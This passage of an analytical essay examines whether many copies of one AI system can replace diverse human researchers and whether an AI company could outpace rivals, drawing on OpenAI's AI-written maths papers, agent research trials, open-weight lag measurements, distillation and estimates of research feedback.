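About 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him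 and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

If at least the formally checked results are new, one system has done work that would normally take specialists in many fields. This is strong evidence that breadth does not always require people with different training. But mathematics suits copies unusually well. The owner can give each copy a different problem, so they hardly duplicate one another's work. Lean can also catch errors in proofs that all the copies would miss, although someone still has to check that each formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

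Without a Lean proof, people have to check the manuscript themselves, and they may struggle. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Sharing can also spread errors. A single wrong sign caused the three withdrawals by invalidating one manuscript and two others that built on it.

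OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and chose which results to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to release the problems the model failed to solve, but it has not done so. Those problems would help show whether copies of one system can replace different people. If the failures had little in common, more attempts might solve many of the problems. But if most of the problems needed the same unfamiliar kind of argument, more copies would probably fail in the same way.

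It is also unclear how much the model relied on other people's recent ideas. Two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had seen their data and used their ideas in an earlier result, a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Infobae reports that OpenAI denied this.

### Two rejected papers

AI agents have done much worse on research questions with no ready-made test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

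The agents did all the necessary engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses were close to the authors'. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and never returned to them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Different AI systems may therefore share weaknesses. If they do, a company could not get all the variety it needed by mixing models.

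Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Still, bias alone probably does not explain such harsh reviews.

More copies might have helped if a few of them had persisted with a good idea. If each copy had a 2 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one good paper. The owner would then have to recognise it. The AI system that reviewed the agents' drafts rejected all of them, but none was good, so we cannot tell whether it would have accepted a good one.

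### When thinking can replace trials

These results differ partly because some problems are easier to solve by thinking than others. Tom Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* compares possible designs to places on a landscape that people can explore only by trying designs out, and it distinguishes three kinds of landscape.

On a random landscape, one trial reveals nothing about any other design, so cleverness hardly helps. Searching for unknown viruses is an example. On a rugged landscape, a trial reveals something about very similar designs but not about distant ones, so a simple rule can make the best available guess. On a regular landscape, a hidden pattern connects distant designs, and anyone who works out the pattern can predict results without a trial. Cunningham's examples of regular landscapes are protein folding and finding candidate drugs.

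Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds cures a disease. If nothing indicates which compound is more likely to work, a laboratory will need about 500 trials on average to find it. If theory can narrow the list to 20 compounds, the laboratory will need about ten. Cunningham points out that AI can therefore be valuable even where tests are expensive. Avoiding 490 trials is worth more when each is a clinical study than when each takes a few seconds of computing.

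But the number of copies may matter less than their ability. On a random landscape, extra copies add nothing once the laboratory is fully booked. If the landscape is regular, the first copy may work out most of the pattern, and other copies with the same data will make much the same predictions. The owner can still use the extra copies on other problems, as OpenAI could with its 4,000, but adding copies won't keep speeding up work on a single problem.

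Cunningham also describes language models as gathering existing knowledge without exploring new points on the landscape. The formally checked proofs are evidence against this, at least in mathematics, where a system can test an idea entirely by computer.

Practical knowledge is different because the best choice often depends on where someone is. A planting depth that works in sandy soil may fail in clay. Like Henrich, Cunningham expects larger societies to find better designs.

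However, the farmers in Cunningham's essay do not experiment enough. Each prefers to copy what already works, and a farmer who tries something new bears all the risk while the neighbours share the benefit. Searchers in Lucas and Moll's model face a similar problem. The owner of many AI copies would keep more of the benefit and could order each copy to try something different.

But every trial would still need a field and a growing season. A million copies with one field would get no more harvests than one copy. To learn faster, the owner would have to buy more land or persuade farmers to use the system on theirs. Copies working on different farms would gain different experience and could pool it far more quickly than farmers do. A company that did this widely could replace much of the variety that now comes from different people, but it would depend on those people for access to their fields,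 machines and customers. It would also need them as an audience for work that succeeds by pleasing people, such as a song or an advertisement.

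## Whether ideas stay inside the AI company that finds them

Even if a company did all its research with copies of one AI system, it would pull away from competitors only if its research sped up further research enough to outpace their copying of its ideas. The recent record of AI developers gives rough figures for both the speedup and the copying.

### How far behind the followers are

The easiest followers to measure are companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. People can use closed models only through a service the developer controls. Epoch AI scores both kinds on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months,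 up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

This test is lenient because Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

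The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in computer security in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the networks it matched a model almost seven months older, although AISI gives this result less weight because it used few networks. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

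AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests. It also does not assume that later open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October 2026 on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities. That lag is longer than AISI's figure for short tasks, but the tests differ, so the gap may not have widened.

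yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a lag of only 3.4 months on another general index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it, though, while the best closed model scored 60. National differences are larger: Epoch AI finds that American companies have made every leading model since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by between four and 14 months.

| What the test covers | Date of the figure | Lag |
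|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, lenient test | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Many benchmarks, strict test | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Another general index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | Model of June 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Model of June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
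| Chinese behind American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |

Most of these figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. Some of that difference may arise because testers run open-weight models through outside services, which can make the models perform worse.

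### How often the lead changes hands

The leading companies are much closer to one another than to the open-weight developers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 22 points separated the first and fourth of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The leaderboard uses a chess-style scale, on which a 22-point lead means that voters would prefer the higher-rated company's answer about 53 per cent of the time.

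OpenAI led in Epoch AI's scores in August 2025 with GPT-5, then lost the lead to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. It regained the lead in December, lost it to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and regained it in March. In three of these four changes, the new leader was ahead by only about 1 point, while the uncertainty range around each score spans about 10 points. We cannot tell which company was ahead at any moment, but neither built a large lead. Leads used to last longer. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

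### What it costs to catch up

A short lag is more impressive if the follower has less computing power. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match a previously reached level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier found a factor of about three. If the first company spends $100 million on computing to train a model, a follower would need $33 million to match it a year later at Ho's rate, or $1.7 million at the top of MIRI's range.

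Ho's estimate uses data that end in 2023 and cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate also covers the later stages, and its trend line runs through the models that used computing most efficiently. In its survey, Epoch AI estimates progress at several-fold a year in the first stage and about tenfold a year across all of training.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks MIRI's figure is too high, partly because developers have tuned recent models more closely to the benchmarks. He also objects that recent models are more likely to have been trained in reasoning. The reply was that reasoning training is itself an improvement in method, as the Transformer was. This is a fair answer if the aim is to measure how little computing a follower needs to catch up, but not if a model gets its score by using more computing on each question.

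The speed at which followers have caught up supports the higher estimates of efficiency growth. With a tenth of the leader's computing, a follower would need about 25 months to catch up if efficiency tripled every year, 12 months if it rose tenfold and 7 months if it rose sixtyfold. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing as training GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

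### How ideas get out

Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines how AI companies with less computing power keep up with the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Companies in their position can copy the leaders' methods, use the leaders' models to improve their own, or find new methods faster than the leaders do, though only the last of these could put them ahead.

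Ideas spread most openly through published papers and open weights, which leaders can use as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published several methods for reducing the computing needed, and a larger company can apply them on more computers. Ideas also spread when researchers gossip or change employers. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but leaders can afford to hire more of the best people. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

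Sometimes knowing that something works is enough for others to build something similar. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed little. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months. DeepSeek seems to have trained its version with about a tenth as much computing as OpenAI used.

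Followers can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, from Claude. About 4 billion are enough to transfer much of a reasoning model's skill to a smaller one. Ho thinks distillation is the most important of these channels and guesses that it lets a follower use several times less computing, but not ten times less.

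How much a follower gains depends on the size of its model. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, correctly answered 71.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 62.1 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8 per cent. Models trained this way may also do well on the tests their developers targeted but poorly elsewhere. To get strong reasoning across many kinds of task, a follower probably still has to train its model by trial and error.

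Copying takes time even when the follower knows what to do. If the follower's training run lasts three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they need to do their own research even though they learn from others.

### What could keep ideas in

Leading AI companies now publish less about their work. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems. Keeping methods secret does little to stop distillation, because a competitor needs only the model's answers. To stop it, a company would have to detect and block customers who collect answers, or limit its best models to its own staff and a few trusted customers. It would then lose revenue, as Hanson expects secretive companies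 to.

Staff moves are harder to prevent, at least while people do the research. Kokotajlo expects fewer ideas to spread this way as AI systems take over the research. Whether companies release open weights depends on their commercial decisions, which change. Baidu began releasing its models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba showed signs in 2026 of turning towards closed ones.

Chinese engineers can still learn an idea under American export controls on AI chips, but they may lack the computing power to use it. This matters most for advances like the Transformer, whose benefits grow with the amount of computing. Ho thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computing abroad, and China may eventually make enough good chips of its own.

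### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags compare models that outsiders can use. If a company keeps its best model to itself, it may be much further ahead:

true lead = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

If the leader uses a new model privately for six months before releasing it, and the follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of four months between the releases means a true lead of ten months. The delay can also lengthen the true lead, because other companies cannot distil a model that only its developer's staff can use.

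The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a chart that gives some evidence of such delays. It shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs. That spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June, then jumped to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it only weeks before its release.

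Some of the ideas behind a released model may also never leave the company. Competitors can match the model's scores with different methods, so they may catch up in results long before they learn how the leader got them. However, such secrets would do little to help a company outgrow everyone else if others kept finding substitutes.

### From a lag to a diffusion rate

A measured lag gives a rough value for the diffusion rate, d, under three assumptions. The follower only copies and does no research, the leader's stock of ideas grows at a steady rate g, and a lag of T years in test scores means an equal lag in ideas. The follower then has the ideas that the leader had T years ago, or e^(−gT) of its present stock. A pure copier settles at d / (d + g) of the leader's level, as in the earlier calculation. Setting these fractions equal gives

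d = g / (e^(gT) − 1).

If we measure the stock of ideas by training efficiency, and that efficiency triples every year, g is 1.10. A four-month lag then gives d = 2.5 a year, which would halve a fixed gap in a little over three months. The table also gives the value of the feedback exponent, ε, above which a small lead would widen. The rows with a 12-month lag allow for unreleased models.

| Lag | Yearly gain in training efficiency | d, per year | Lead widens if ε is above |
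|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3-fold | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| 7 months | 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 months | 10-fold | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 12 months | 3-fold | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 0.26 | 0.11 |

These values of d are probably too high, because followers also do their own research and the calculation attributes all their progress to copying. But the calculation may also underestimate d in one respect, because followers have fewer computers, so their methods may be closer to the leader's than their models are.

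The measured lags also show only how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower keeps its pace, which it may not do after an unusually large advance or a new restriction on chips.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

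The other side of the comparison is the strength of feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and eight colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computers stayed the same. In the terms used here, this happens when ε is above zero.

They estimate that feedback can sustain an acceleration only if a model that is 1 point better on Epoch AI's index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1 per cent rise in efficiency takes about 1 per cent more effort. A model gains 1 point for each 15 per cent or so of extra efficiency, so each point takes about 15 per cent more effort.

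The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, the gain was about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A gain of less than twofold over 16 points is under 4.5 per cent per point. Anthropic's estimate, too, is the company's own judgement, which outsiders cannot check.

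The threshold is also uncertain. If training efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold, each increase in effort produces about twice as much progress, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The fourfold estimate would then exceed it, but the twofold one still would not. An average may also hide a recent rise. If all of a fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would have averaged 19 per cent per point over those 8. Cunningham and a co-author call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs him. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

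Cunningham and his colleagues offer a second way to estimate the same quantity, based on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. Earlier estimates imply that a model 1 point better is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. If running copies takes up a tenth of the research budget, the better model raises total research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI systems. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but no company has published the share of its research budget that goes to running AI systems.

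Measures of output can exaggerate the feedback. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code its engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If writing code had been half of their work and the other half took as long as before, they would do the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck.

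Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of the next research step with its staff's. Claude's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. If this result holds outside the company, it is more direct evidence of whether AI can replace researchers than the volume of code is.

An acceleration might also be short. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the rest to people. Further progress would then depend on the parts of the work that AI cannot improve, as in the earlier example of the partly automated laboratory. Experiments are another limit. Together with other development work, they took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that more productive researchers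 can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, so a rapid advance alone is not evidence of strong feedback.

For one company to pull away, feedback has to pass the threshold and also work faster than rivals can copy. Assuming λ = 1, the table and Cunningham and his colleagues' figures together give the gain in research that each index point would have to bring. That gain is about 50 per cent with a four-month lag and threefold progress, about 13 per cent with a seven-month lag and tenfold progress, and 9 per cent with a 12-month lag and tenfold progress. Anthropic's twofold ceiling is well below all three, but the staff's fourfold estimate just reaches the lowest. A company that kept its best models private for several months could therefore be much closer to pulling away than the lag between released models suggests.

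An AI company might still pull ahead only in AI research. Cunningham and his colleagues expect AI to improve first at tasks whose results a computer can check easily, such as making training more efficient, and think these gains might not carry over to the rest of the economy. In that case, a company could get far ahead of its competitors on benchmarks while its output grew much more slowly.
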